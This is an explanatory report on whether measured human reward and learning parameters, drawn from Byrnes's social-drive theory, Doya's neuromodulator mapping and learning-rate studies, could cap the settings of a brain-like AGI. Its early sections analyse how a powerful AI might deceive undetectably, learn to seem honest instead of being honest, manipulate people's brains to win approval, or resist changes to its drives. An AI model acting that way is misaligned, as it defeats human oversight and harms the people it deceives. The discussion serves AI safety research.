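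A machine that could never feel spite might be bad at noticing it in others, because in Byrnes's theory people recognise an emotion partly by using the system that produces it in themselves. He suggests the machine may need a very small amount of spite, or may need some only during training, though he hopes for a workaround. One commenter on the *Notes* doubts that the friendly and hostile halves can be separated at all, and expects a more capable system to resist the attempt more strongly, but offers no evidence.

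Human hostility also has uses. Byrnes thinks people punish those who break norms partly because anger temporarily makes them see the norm-breakers as enemies. He is not worried about bullies, because a machine without spite could still oppose them out of sympathy for their victims. Manipulators may be harder to deal with. Byrnes notes that anyone who cares about others' feelings can be manipulated by people who fake them. A person who discovers the trick can start to see the faker as an enemy and stop sympathising, but a machine with its parameter fixed at "friend" would keep sympathising and have to rely on reasoning to refuse what the faker wants.

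Removing spite looks easier to defend than raising compassion. It eliminates a familiar danger, and testers could check beforehand whether the machine still recognised spite in people. Raising compassion moves the machine towards an upper limit, and nobody knows where that limit is.

### Honesty when nobody can catch the machine

The upper limit on sympathy depends on Approval Reward, which has to restrain sympathy. Byrnes therefore asks in the *Notes* whether wanting people's approval would still make a machine behave well if it were far more powerful than they are.

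His pessimist starts from introspection. When Byrnes feels tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. This works because someone might catch him. A superintelligence could invent lies that nobody could detect, so it would never picture being caught. Worse, a machine that wanted admiration might alter people's brains so that they adored it.

People hesitate to break norms even when they are sure no one will find out. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed, opaque box with a giant spider inside, which is unnerving even for someone who knows the spider can't escape. But he claims only that the reluctance exists in the short term, and he says it may be very small.

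The optimist answers that wanting approval also produces pride, which does not depend on an audience. People care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, who can't be brainwashed into approving of them. On reflection, Byrnes notices that he worries about lying even to people who wouldn't much mind, and that he readily contradicts people who will think less of him for it. His honesty therefore seems to come mainly from pride in being honest and correct, and less from fear of exposure.

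The pessimist doubts that pride can last without occasional contact with real approval and real shame, since people tend to behave strangely or badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist also suggests that pride's need for real approval might depend on a parameter that programmers could change, which would be another departure from human settings, made to preserve pride.

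It might also be impossible. A machine that keeps learning from people's reactions will also learn from its successful lies. As Byrnes points out in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a penalty for lying is really a penalty for getting caught, because only a detected lie triggers it. But if the machine stops learning from reactions, its old lessons may lose their meaning as the world and its own concepts change. Byrnes finds both options unappealing but leans towards continued learning, which is what people do.

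Byrnes thinks that whether good motives survive an imbalance of power depends on how they develop. A machine that sought a particular person's approval would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because seeming honest has more effect on how that person reacts. He has more hope for a machine that hates confusion, loves understanding, and comes to take pride in sharing what it has understood, though he admits that this is convoluted.

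The evidence on both sides is thin. Much of it is one man's account of his own conscience, and he describes himself as more scrupulous about honesty and more neurotic than most people. Measuring the strength of Approval Reward precisely in thousands of people would not settle the matter either. Designers could match the human strength exactly in a machine and still not know what it does in someone who cannot be caught, because no human has ever been in that position.

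### Measuring the gain in people

An experimenter could try to measure sympathy as a ratio. Suppose a volunteer would pay £10 to avoid a mild electric shock and £4 to spare a friend the same shock. The ratio, 0.4, doesn't depend on any unit of reward, and a designer could in principle aim for it in any machine that had something like pain.

The ratio would be hard to interpret because it would combine several quantities. The friend may be grateful and the experimenter is watching, so part of the £4 pays for approval. The rest depends on the friendship, the volunteer's arousal and how painful they think the shock is for the friend. Keeping the payment secret would help, but if Byrnes is right, people feel a faint fear of discovery even when they don't believe they will be discovered.

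Past experience affects the ratio too. USC Dornsife reports that in research by its psychologists, published in *Psychological Science*, people came to care more about someone whose joy had brought them rewards. The effect was subtle but continued after the rewards stopped. Tests of empathy therefore measure what people have learned as well as the innate gain, but a designer needs only the innate gain.

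Measuring the body and brain directly raises other problems. The locus coeruleus, the brain's main arousal centre, can change its activity within half a second. Pupil size follows arousal to within about a second, and skin conductance is slower. Byrnes cites a 2025 paper by Luskin and colleagues as a reason to doubt that arousal is a single quantity. Ordinary brain scans average activity over blocks a few millimetres wide, which are too coarse to separate the many tiny groups of neurons in the hypothalamus.

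Researchers can examine such groups one at a time in animals. In 2025, Liu and colleagues published work on a circuit for loneliness in mice, which Byrnes considers separate from the one for sympathy. He believes that a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain is years rather than decades away, and that with enough funding a human one could exist before AGI. A diagram might show whether the sympathy circuit he proposes exists, but it would not by itself show how strongly the circuit acts. One brain would also give at most one value, and establishing a human range requires values from many people.

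Psychological experiments might test the theory more cheaply, but Byrnes doubts that they are worth the time. A commenter on *Social drives 1* suggested recording volunteers' cheek and brow muscles while they thought about the good and bad sides of the same person, to see whether friendly and hostile reactions alternate, as the theory predicts, or occur together. Byrnes replied that he could explain either result. He said the same of a proposed study of stage fright, in which people with more of it might look at the audience more because eye contact causes the fear, or less because they are avoiding eye contact. This is a fair warning about weak experiments, but it also counts against using the theory to set a limit, because we can't infer the value of g from an experiment if the theory is compatible with either outcome.

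Byrnes plans to turn to research on personality, because he believes that differences between people lie largely in how strong their innate drives are. One reader of the *Notes* warned him that he might have to start almost from scratch, because so little research connects personality to genes or the brain. Even a successful study would at first only rank people, and a programmer who knew that someone was more compassionate than 90% of the population still wouldn't know what number to enter.

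## Doya's mapping of brain chemicals onto learning settings

If a brain chemical did the same job as a setting in a learning program, researchers could measure its effect in people and use the result to choose the setting's value. Kenji Doya, a computational neuroscientist in Japan, made the clearest attempt to find such chemicals. In *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion* (1999), he proposed a matching chemical for each of four quantities in reinforcement learning, and he published a full version in 2002.

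Engineers had to find the settings of a learning robot by trial and error, and the right values depended on the task, so most such robots worked only in laboratories. Yet even primitive animals adjust to unfamiliar surroundings. Doya inferred that brains tune their own settings, and he suspected that they do so with neuromodulators, chemicals that small groups of cells deep in the brain release over very wide areas. A signal that reaches nearly everywhere can't carry much detail, but it could broadcast a single number.

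In Doya's scheme, dopamine carries the reward prediction error, serotonin sets the discount factor, noradrenaline sets the inverse temperature, and acetylcholine sets the learning rate.

### The four quantities in the equations

The update rule at the start of this report dealt only with immediate rewards. Doya's version also looks ahead. The value of a situation s is the total reward the learner expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

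V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and γ is the discount factor. A reward of 10 three steps away adds 7.29 to the value if γ is 0.9, but only 1.25 if γ is 0.5. The learner therefore becomes more patient as γ rises and more impulsive as it falls. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, from a textbook by Doya's present institute, OIST in Okinawa, gives the rule of thumb that a learner looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 10 steps at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99.

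A higher discount factor is not always better. In *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2003), Schweighofer and Doya point out that an animal has to eat before it starves, and that nobody can predict far ahead in a world that keeps changing. They also note that discounting by γ is equivalent to not discounting but having a 1 − γ chance of dying at every step.

The reward prediction error now includes the value of the next situation, s′:

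δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a learner in a situation worth 5 gets no reward but arrives somewhere worth 8. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0 + 7.2 − 5 = 2.2, so things have turned out better than expected although nothing has been paid out yet. The learner works out δ afresh at each step, so the designer does not set it. As in the simpler rule, the learner then adds the fraction α of the error to its estimate:

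V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

A learner with a learning rate of α effectively averages over its last 1/α outcomes, or about ten when α is 0.1. If α is too high, the learner's estimates may swing back and forth.

The inverse temperature, β, appears in the rule for choosing, which engineers call softmax. For two options with estimated values Q_A and Q_B, the probability of choosing A is:

P(A) = e^(βQ_A) / (e^(βQ_A) + e^(βQ_B))

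If two options are worth 6 and 4, the learner picks the better one 55% of the time when β is 0.1 and 88% of the time when β is 1. Schweighofer and Doya recommend starting with a low β, so that the learner explores, and raising it as the learner finds out which options give more reward.

They also wrote a program that tuned its own α, β and γ while it learned. The tuning needed two more settings, plus three for each simulated neuromodulator, and they asked whether those would need tuning in turn. If people adjust their learning rates all the time, holding a machine to human settings means copying the rule people use to adjust them, which has settings of its own.

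### Dopamine and the prediction error

The dopamine match has the best support. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, mice turned a wheel left or right, and their only reward was a one-second burst of activity that researchers triggered in their dopamine neurons with light. Turning one way triggered the burst 70% of the time and turning the other way 10%, and the researchers swapped these odds without warning. The mice adjusted their choices by trial and error, much as they would have for food.

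*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports evidence about how the brain computes the error. Stimulating cells in the striatum that seem to represent value made dopamine neurons respond roughly as the term γV(s′) − V(s) requires, with a rise followed by a somewhat larger fall. The ratio of the rise to the fall gives γ, so the discount factor in this circuit seems to depend on local wiring, without any obvious role for serotonin.

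Dopamine might carry the error alone or the error multiplied by the learning rate. If it carried the product, a recording would combine a signal with a setting. *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates* (Mah, Golden and Constantinople, 2024) tested this in rats that worked for water. A tone announced one of five reward sizes, the largest 16 times the smallest, and the offers came in unmarked blocks of high, low or mixed rewards. Rats started the next trial sooner when recent offers had been good, so the researchers used these start times to estimate how highly each rat valued its situation and how fast it was revising that valuation.

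Across 347 rats, learning rates were higher in the first ten trials of a mixed block than in the last ten. The researchers then measured dopamine release in 14 rats in the core of the nucleus accumbens, part of the lower striatum. If dopamine carried the product of the learning rate and the prediction error, the same error should have released more dopamine early in a block. They found no difference, so something else presumably sets the learning rate.

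Coddington and colleagues reported in 2023 that dopamine in the same region does set the rate of learning. Mah and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their rats already knew the task, while Coddington's animals were learning it from scratch. If that is right, the exception is awkward, because a brain-like AGI would also start out knowing nothing.

### Serotonin and patience

Doya's group has spent years testing the match between serotonin and the discount factor. In 2011 Miyazaki and colleagues found that serotonin neurons in rats fired more while the animals waited for food or water. Later they activated these neurons in mice with light, and the mice held their noses in the waiting port longer. *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations* (Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki, 2021) rules out some simpler explanations. The light did not prolong nose-poking when no reward was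 due, so the mice were not doing it for the stimulation. They also ran to the food at normal speed, so the light had not just made them sluggish.

But the effect was largest when a reward was likely and its timing was uncertain, which simple discounting does not explain well. The group now thinks the stimulation made the mice more confident that the reward would come. Someone may stay at a bus stop because they don't mind waiting or because they are sure the bus is coming, and only the first reason involves the discount factor.

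The effect also depended on where the serotonin went, which a single figure for the whole brain would not show. Stimulating the fibres that run to the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, prolonged waiting almost as much as stimulating the neurons at their source. Stimulating those that run to the medial prefrontal cortex prolonged waiting only when the timing of the reward was uncertain. Stimulation in the nucleus accumbens did not prolong waiting, but in a different task it made mice more willing to choose a larger, later reward.

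Human evidence weakly supports the original proposal. Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans*, combined 107 placebo-controlled drug studies of healthy volunteers. Raising serotonin reduced the discounting of rewards by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.67), and raising dopamine reduced it by 0.08. However, most of the serotonin studies lowered serotonin, by depleting the amino acid the body makes it from, and the reviewers reversed the sign of those results, assuming that raising serotonin would have the opposite effect. Even if the effect is real, a programmer could not use a shift in standard deviations to choose between discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99.

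Doya and colleagues have since proposed a broader theory in which serotonin signals how much time and how many resources are available. They list 15 things serotonin might adjust, including the discount factor, the learning rate and exploration. Doya's original mapping assigned the learning rate to acetylcholine and exploration to noradrenaline. They acknowledge that many observations don't fit the new theory.

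### Many discount factors in one brain

The 1999 equations have a single discount factor, γ, but the brain seems to have many. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, trained eight mice to associate four smells with water that arrived after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or about 9.4 seconds. They recorded from 50 dopamine neurons and measured how quickly each neuron's response to the smell shrank as the delay grew. Some neurons responded strongly only to smells that signalled the shortest delays, while others still responded well to smells that signalled long ones. The discount factors of individual neurons were correlated across two tasks, which suggests that the discount factor is a property of the cell.

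Rats and monkeys show something similar. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that in rats the time horizon shortens from the lower striatum to its upper outer part. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* reports one monkey neuron with a fitted discount factor of 0.66 and another with a factor of zero, meaning that it responded only to immediate reward.

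Having several discount factors is useful because the learner can combine their estimates to work out both the size of a reward and its delay. With only a factor of 0.5 per second, a reward of 2 after one second and a reward of 4 after two seconds are both worth 1, so the learner can't tell them apart. Adding a second estimate with a factor of 0.9 is enough to distinguish them, since the rewards are then worth 1.8 and 3.24.

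Averaging those two estimates also produces a pattern of discounting that no single γ can reproduce. A reward loses 30% of its value in the first second of delay, because the average of 0.9 and 0.5 is 0.7. In the tenth second, the average falls by only about 10% more, because the estimate that uses 0.5 is already close to zero. People discount in roughly this way, steeply at first and then more gently, so a limit would have to specify the whole spread of factors and how the brain weighs them.

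It is also unclear how discount factors measured over seconds relate to human plans. Even at 0.9 per second, a reward one minute away keeps only 0.2% of its value, yet people save for pensions. They presumably use some other mechanism, perhaps imagining the pension and feeling good about it now. If so, a machine could have human discount factors in its reward circuits and still plan centuries ahead.

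The right discount factor per step also depends on the machine's speed. A machine that takes a thousand steps per second needs a factor of about 0.9999 per step to match 0.9 per second. If it used 0.9 per step, it would give significant weight only to rewards within about the next hundredth of a second. Someone would have to decide whether a human value refers to time in the world or to the number of thoughts.

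### Several candidates for the learning rate

In *Acetylcholine = Learning rate (aka plasticity)*, Byrnes defends Doya's mapping of acetylcholine onto the learning rate. He expects the brain to have some way of changing its learning rate, since a person fighting a lion should remember more of what happens than a person sitting by a campfire. As far as he can tell, acetylcholine is present in every part of the brain that learns. Blocking one class of its receptors causes severe amnesia for new events, and stimulating the acetylcholine fibres that run to part of the amygdala speeds up learning. He also cites a study in which volunteers took scopolamine, a drug that blocks acetylcholine. They could still hold things in mind and recall old memories, but did worse on tasks that required forming new ones.

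Byrnes says dopamine can't be the learning rate, even though dopamine causes learning. Dopamine can fall below its baseline to signal disappointment, but a learning rate can't be negative. The brain also learns to predict things that involve no reward, and that learning needs a rate too.

Byrnes says he is no expert on acetylcholine and has only skimmed the literature. The amnesia caused by scopolamine shows that learning requires acetylcholine, but not that doubling acetylcholine doubles the learning rate, since blocking anything that learning requires would stop it. Byrnes also expects acetylcholine to have other functions, and scopolamine did slow the volunteers' reactions.

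Serotonin is another candidate for setting the learning rate. Grossman, Bari and Cohen (2022), in *Serotonin neurons modulate learning rate through uncertainty*, recorded serotonin neurons in mice that foraged while the payoffs kept changing. As with the café visits, the best learning rate depends on whether payoffs have changed or are just noisy, so a good learner has to keep track of uncertainty. The neurons' activity tracked two kinds of uncertainty in the researchers' model. When the researchers temporarily silenced the neurons, the mice's learning changed in the same way as the model's did when it could no longer adjust its learning rate.

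Matias, Lottem and colleagues, in *Activity patterns of serotonin neurons underlying cognitive flexibility*, found that serotonin neurons in mice respond to good and bad surprises alike, which would suit a signal to learn faster. Iigaya and colleagues found that stimulating these neurons raised the learning rate, but only after long pauses between trials. That is hard to reconcile with the newer theory from Doya's group, in which more serotonin means more time and so slower learning. Serotonin may also not be a setting at all. In *Serotonin predictively encodes value*, Grossman, Cohen and colleagues argue that its activity represents the future reward the animal expects, a quantity like V.

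The best human test concerned dopamine and noradrenaline. In *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning*, Cook, Swart and colleagues (2019) gave 102 volunteers 20 mg of methylphenidate, which makes more of both chemicals available, on one day and a placebo on another. The volunteers chose between a blue box and a green box to win points. The chances of winning stayed the same for 50 to 60 trials in stable phases and changed every 10 to 30 trials in volatile phases. The volunteers also saw advice, shown as a frame around one box, that was sometimes good and sometimes bad.

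On the placebo, the average learning rate was 0.331 in stable phases and 0.329 in volatile ones. On the drug it was 0.299 and 0.353, so volunteers adjusted their learning rate to the volatility. The drug had no significant effect on how they learned about the advice, and their accuracy stayed at 69%. The average inverse temperature was 3.35 on the drug and 3.09 on the placebo, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.25).

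Under Doya's scheme, a drug that boosts noradrenaline should change the inverse temperature, but the drug changed the adjustment of the learning rate instead. This doesn't refute Doya's matching of noradrenaline to inverse temperature, because the drug also boosts dopamine and may have had an effect on inverse temperature that was too small to detect. The result fits better with the computer model in *Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner*, where the locus coeruleus, the brain's main source of noradrenaline, selects the learning rate.

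Noradrenaline levels would be hard to interpret in any case. According to OIST, researchers have linked short bursts of activity in the locus coeruleus to exploiting the best option and steady activity to exploring others, so the average level could stay the same while its effect on choice reversed. People also don't keep a single inverse temperature. *Decision Confidence and Outcome Variability Optimally Regulate Separate Aspects of Hyperparameter Setting* reports that volunteers who had little confidence in one choice tended to explore more on the next.

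### Why choices don't reveal the absolute strength of reward

Reward gains have no chemical in Doya's scheme, so researchers would have to infer them from behaviour. The softmax rule shows why choices reveal only the relative strength of the gains. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by e^(βQ_A) gives:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q_A − Q_B)))

If every reward is multiplied by a number c and all estimates start at zero, every prediction error and every estimate becomes c times as large. If β is also divided by c, the exponent contains (β/c)(cQ_A − cQ_B), which equals the original β(Q_A − Q_B). The choice probabilities therefore stay the same on every trial.

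Suppose option A is worth 6, option B is worth 4 and β is 0.5. The exponent is −1, so the learner chooses A 73% of the time. A second learner gets ten times the reward from everything, so its options are worth 60 and 40, but its β is 0.05. It also chooses A 73% of the time, so nobody could distinguish the two learners by their choices alone, however long the record.

The ratio between the gains on two drives can be inferred from a learner's choices. Suppose option A offers 6 units of food and 2 of company, and option B offers 4 of food and 5 of company. With both gains at 1, the totals are 8 and 9, and with β at 0.5 the learner chooses A 38% of the time. Multiplying both gains by ten and dividing β by ten changes nothing. But if only the food gain doubles, the totals become 14 and 13, and the learner chooses A 62% of the time. Changing β could not have reversed the preference, because β only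 makes a preference stronger or weaker. If a learner finds A and B equally attractive, its food gain must be 1.5 times its company gain, since A's 2 extra units of food then exactly offset B's 3 extra units of company.

A rule that no reward gain may exceed its human value would therefore not constrain a machine's behavior on its own. A developer could divide all the gains by ten and multiply β by ten, and the machine would behave the same way. A workable rule would limit the ratios between gains, together with the product of β and one of the gains. Even the ratios can be compared only if each drive, such as the drive for companionship, is measured in the same unit for people and machines.

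The exact cancellation depends on softmax and on rewards that scale evenly. Some programs take the best option most of the time and a random one otherwise. Their choices depend only on the order of the values, so the overall scale has no effect. In a brain, where reward signals probably level off, very large rewards might reveal something about the scale. Direct dopamine recordings measure firing rates or the brightness of a fluorescent sensor, and nobody knows how much reward a given brightness represents, so they don't easily reveal the scale.

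Drug research has a related problem, in that Mkrtchian and colleagues found it hard to separate the learning rate from sensitivity to reward or punishment. In the few studies that estimated both, raising serotonin increased people's learning rate for punishment but reduced their sensitivity to it.

### What could carry a numerical limit

The best-supported match is between dopamine and the prediction error, but the error is an output of the calculation, so it gives a designer no setting to limit. Serotonin probably affects patience, but no one can convert an amount of it into a discount factor. Acetylcholine matters for learning, though at least two other chemicals seem to help set the learning rate. The case for noradrenaline as the inverse temperature is the weakest of the four. None of the matches is firm enough to turn a measurement of a chemical in people into a limit in code. The limits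 would have to come from models fitted to people's behaviour, but the learning rates in those models differ widely between people and depend on details such as the timing of rewards.

Those numbers are also meaningful only if the model is right. Mah's rats revised their estimates faster when they had reason to believe that a new block had begun, so a fixed learning rate fitted to all their choices would be too low just after a change and too high later. OIST describes work by Ito and Doya in which a model that switches between a few fixed strategies fitted rats' choices better than reinforcement learning models did. It also describes artificial networks that adapt to new payoffs while their connection weights stay frozen, so the configured learning rate plays no part in that adaptation.

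A true brain-like AGI would avoid this mismatch because, by definition, it would use the brain's own algorithm. But its builders would then have to limit the settings that algorithm has. A learner that infers whether the world has changed may have an assumption about how often changes occur instead of a fixed learning rate. If it assumes a change every 20 trials, it will abandon old beliefs much sooner than if it assumes one every 2,000. A cap on the learning rate α would not restrain it in either case. The builders would instead have to keep the assumed frequency of change within the human range, but Doya's scheme does not include that setting.

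## Measured learning rates in people and mice

Psychologists estimate people's learning rates by having volunteers play a simple game for points. They then find the learning rate and other settings that would make a learning program most likely to make the same choices. The results often conflict. In some studies of young people, the learning rate rises with age, while in others it falls, or peaks or dips in adolescence.

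Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, suspected that the games caused the conflict. They recruited 291 people aged 8 to 30 to play three games in one session, and compared the results of the 247 who completed all three well enough.

### Three games, three learning rates

In the butterfly game, a player sees one of four butterflies and guesses which of two flowers it prefers. A butterfly's preference never changes, but a right guess earns a point only 70% of the time, and a wrong guess earns one 30% of the time. In the box game, the player looks for gold coins in two boxes, one that has a coin 75% of the time and one that is always empty. The boxes occasionally swap roles without warning. In the key game, the player learns which of three keys goes with each picture. Only the right key earns a point, and it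 always does, but the player has to remember up to five pictures at once.

After a rewarded choice, the average learning rate was 0.07 in the key game, 0.22 in the butterfly game and 0.77 in the box game. A learner that started out expecting no reward would need ten rewards in a row to get halfway to the right estimate at a rate of 0.07, three at 0.22 and one at 0.77.

Learning rates in the two games hardly overlapped. If the values follow a bell curve, 95% of players had a learning rate between about 0.04 and 0.40 in the butterfly game, and between 0.55 and 0.99 in the box game. A machine with a learning rate of 0.3 would be within the normal range for the butterfly game but slower than almost every player in the box game. A designer could combine the two ranges into one human range, but it would run from nearly 0 to nearly 1 and exclude almost nothing.

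Much of the difference makes sense if players adjust their learning rates to the game. In the box game, a single coin shows which box is right, and what the player has learned becomes wrong at the next swap, so learning fast works better. In the butterfly game, the butterflies' preferences never change but the feedback is often misleading, so it works better to average the feedback over many guesses.

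The low rate in the key game is more surprising, because a single point there shows which key is right. The best-fitting model of that game included a separate short-term memory that holds recent answers and gradually loses them. This memory probably accounted for most of the quick learning, so the learning rate described only the slow remainder. The model of the butterfly game had no such memory, but players' short-term memory in the key game helped to predict their learning rates in the butterfly game. The butterfly game's rate of 0.22 therefore seems to combine two processes that the key game's model separates. An engineer who copied the key game's rate of 0.07 into a machine without the short-term memory would get a machine that learns much more slowly than the people who were measured.

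Each game had its own best-fitting model, so part of the gap may come from the models rather than the players. Eckstein and colleagues could not rule this out, because any single model would have been too simple for some games or needlessly complex for others.

### What carried over between games

People kept their rank from one game to the next to some extent, but the links were weak. Players who learned quickly from rewards in the butterfly game tended to do so in each of the other games, and the same was true of decision noise, the tendency to choose something other than the best-looking option. After allowing for age, the strongest link was 0.28, for decision noise in the butterfly and box games, where 0 would mean no link. Neither quantity showed a detectable link between the box game and the key game, which had the least in common.

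In all three games, decision noise fell and learning from rewards became faster from childhood to adulthood, with both changes levelling off.

The learning rate for unrewarded choices did not carry over between the games at all. In the box game it was lowest at about ages 13 to 15, while in the key game it rose until early adulthood. If anything, players with a high rate in one game tended to have a low rate in the other. The games' rules may again explain the difference. In the key game, players miss a point only when they choose the wrong key, so they should react to every miss. In the box game, the right box is empty a quarter of the time, so a player who reacts strongly to one miss will often leave the right box.

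Poor measurement could also produce weak links between games. To check, Eckstein and colleagues simulated players who had the same settings in every game, and analysed their choices in the same way. They found clear links in the simulated data. For most settings and pairs of games, the links were significantly weaker among real players than among simulated ones. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that nobody can measure a person's "intrinsic learning rate".

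That conclusion is a problem for any single-number limit. Decision noise is a slightly better candidate than the learning rate, because people's ranks and the effect of age were more consistent. Its absolute value still changed from game to game. The average temperature (1 divided by the inverse temperature) was 0.33 in the box game and 0.095 in the butterfly game.

### Measuring the same people twice

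A designer could still choose one game as the standard and measure both people and machines on it, but the results would be useful only if people got roughly the same score when they played again. Psychologists call this test-retest reliability, the share of measured variation between people that persists when they are measured again.

In *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour*, Williams, FitzGibbon and colleagues (2025) had 150 people play a game much like the box game twice, nearly two weeks apart. The average learning rate was 0.71 both times, close to the 0.77 that Eckstein's players had after rewards. Individual rates ranged from about 0.35 to 0.95. Their reliability was good to excellent when the researchers used the whole group's results to help estimate each person's rate, but poor when they fitted each person's data separately.

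Williams and colleagues also discuss evidence that the usual methods can recover learning rates well from simulated players, whose settings really are fixed, but less well from people. People also tend to react more strongly to negative feedback when they are stressed and less strongly when they are happy.

The design of the game can matter even more. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025) showed 103 people a conveyor belt of robots. For each type of robot, players had to learn whether to press a key to repair it or do nothing, and the feedback was misleading 20% of the time. Players repeated the game after 3, 14 and 28 days, and the reliability of some settings was as low as 0.379.

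The players became too good at the game, choosing correctly 85% of the time in the first session and nearly always afterwards. Every robot that needed repair had a counterpart that didn't, so a clever player could work out one from the other without further feedback. As their play improved, the fitted settings changed. Within three days, the group's average sensitivity to points had almost tripled, and its learning rate for rewards had fallen. It isn't obvious which session shows the human value, especially for comparison with a machine that might play the game a million times.

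Zorowitz and colleagues then redesigned the game with 24 types of robot instead of eight, showed each type only 8 to 12 times, and stopped pairing them predictably. With 110 new players, reliability rose to between about 0.70 and 0.99. The rank correlation between sessions for the reward learning rate rose from 0.40 to 0.85. Low reliability is therefore avoidable, and a designer who wanted a standard test could probably have a reliable one. But a reliable test based on one game may not show how fast someone learns in another.

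The people in these studies are not a cross-section either. Williams and colleagues excluded 58 people who did no better than chance in at least one session. Zorowitz and colleagues excluded 45 of the 148 people who signed up for their first experiment, mostly for scoring near chance. These exclusions are reasonable, because a learning rate fitted to random key presses means little. But the resulting range covers only people who learned the game, so a limit based on it would leave out the slowest human learners.

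### How noise widens a range

Suppose people's stable learning rates have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so that 95% of people are between about 0.30 and 0.70. Each measurement adds noise from mood, luck and inattention. Reliability compares the two sources of variation:

reliability = stable variance / (stable variance + noise variance)

Reliability is the stable variance divided by the variance a researcher measures, so the measured standard deviation is the stable one divided by the square root of the reliability. At a reliability of 0.4, the measured standard deviation is 1/√0.4, or about 1.6, times the stable one. The researcher would find a standard deviation of 0.158 instead of 0.1 and report that 95% of people are between about 0.19 and 0.81.

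A machine with a learning rate of 0.78 would fall well within that limit. Only about one person in 400 has a true rate that high, but because of noise, many more measure that high on any given day. If the ranges for ten settings are each 1.6 times too wide, together they allow about 100 times as many combinations as they should.

More reliable tests inflate the ranges less. Zorowitz and colleagues also calculated reliability as a ratio of variances, as the formula requires. By that measure, the reward learning rate had a reliability of 0.68 in the first version of their game and 0.90 in the second, so the ranges would be about 22% and 6% too wide.

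Using group data to steady individual estimates narrows the range instead, because it pulls each estimate towards the average. In the simplest version, at a reliability of 0.4, each person's estimate keeps only 40% of its distance from the average. The standard deviation of the estimates then shrinks from 0.158 to 0.063, and the reported range is about 0.38 to 0.62. More than a fifth of people have stable learning rates outside that range. The same data can therefore produce a range that is much too wide or much too narrow, depending on the analysis.

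A designer who knows the reliability can correct for either error, but reliability is hard to measure. Williams and colleagues used simulations to find how many volunteers a study needs to estimate the shares of stable and other variation to within five percentage points, with 80% confidence. For the stable variation in fitted settings such as the learning rate, the median was 68 volunteers. Some measures of behaviour needed more than 300, while reliability studies commonly have about 30.

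### Learning and the time between rewards

Psychologists' games usually present a new choice every few seconds. An experiment on mice suggests that this timing affects how much an animal or person learns from each reward. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, played thirsty mice a quarter-second tone and gave them a drop of sugar water a second later. A mouse that has learned the connection starts licking at the tone, before the sugar water arrives. Every group got the same tone and reward, but the pause before the next tone varied between groups, from 30 seconds to an hour.

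| Pause before the next tone | Average pairings needed to learn | Pairings multiplied by pause |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When the pause between pairings grew twentyfold, from 30 seconds to 10 minutes, the number of pairings the mice needed to learn fell twentyfold. They needed about an hour and a half of training whatever the pause. Removing nine out of ten pairings didn't slow learning, because the mice learned ten times as much from each one that remained. Dopamine followed the same pattern, first responding to the tone after an average of 36 pairings with the one-minute pause and 3.6 with the ten-minute pause.

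The rule failed when the pauses lasted an hour. Under the rule, mice should have learned after 1.3 pairings, but they took 3.6, which is still very fast. The averages leave out three mice that never learned, all from groups with short pauses, and some groups had only five or six mice.

Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The faster learning of mice with long pauses wasn't due to their having only six rewards a day, which might have made each one more exciting. Mice that had six rewards a day at one-minute intervals learned as slowly as those that had 50, even if they then stayed in the apparatus for another 55 minutes. Hearing fewer sounds wasn't the reason either, since playing irrelevant tones every minute didn't slow learning in the mice with ten-minute pauses.

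The researchers also tested whether the time between tones or the time between rewards set the learning rate. They played a tone every minute but rewarded only half of the tones, at random. Mice should have needed about 91 rewards if the time between tones set the rate, and about 44 if the time between rewards did. They needed 45, although two of the ten mice never showed learning in their licking. When the researchers rewarded only a tenth of the tones, dopamine began to respond after a median of five rewards, compared with four in mice that were rewarded after every tone but had ten minutes between rewards. In a separate experiment with electric shocks, mice needed a third as many shocks when the time between shocks was tripled.

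### The explanation and a rival

Standard prediction-error models do not predict this rule. In a simple, predictable task, the learning rate is whatever number the modeller chooses. Burke and colleagues explain their result with a model called ANCCR, in which the brain learns backwards from rewards. Each time a reward arrives, the animal updates its estimate of how often the tone comes before a reward. It then works out how often a reward follows the tone, which is what it needs to know when it hears one, using Bayes' rule:

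P(reward | tone) = P(tone | reward) × P(reward) / P(tone)

Suppose an hour contains 12 tones and 6 rewards, and a tone comes before every reward. P(tone | reward) is 1, and rewards are half as common as tones, so the chance of a reward after a tone is one half.

The calculation works in a changing world only if its parts cover the same stretch of the past. The animal can continuously track how common tones and rewards are, but it updates P(tone | reward) only when a reward arrives. If its memory covers 6,000 seconds (an invented figure) and rewards come every 60 seconds, it has to average over about 100 rewards, so each should count for 1/100. If rewards come every 600 seconds, it averages over only ten, so each should count for 1/10. The learning rate per reward therefore grows in proportion to the time between rewards.

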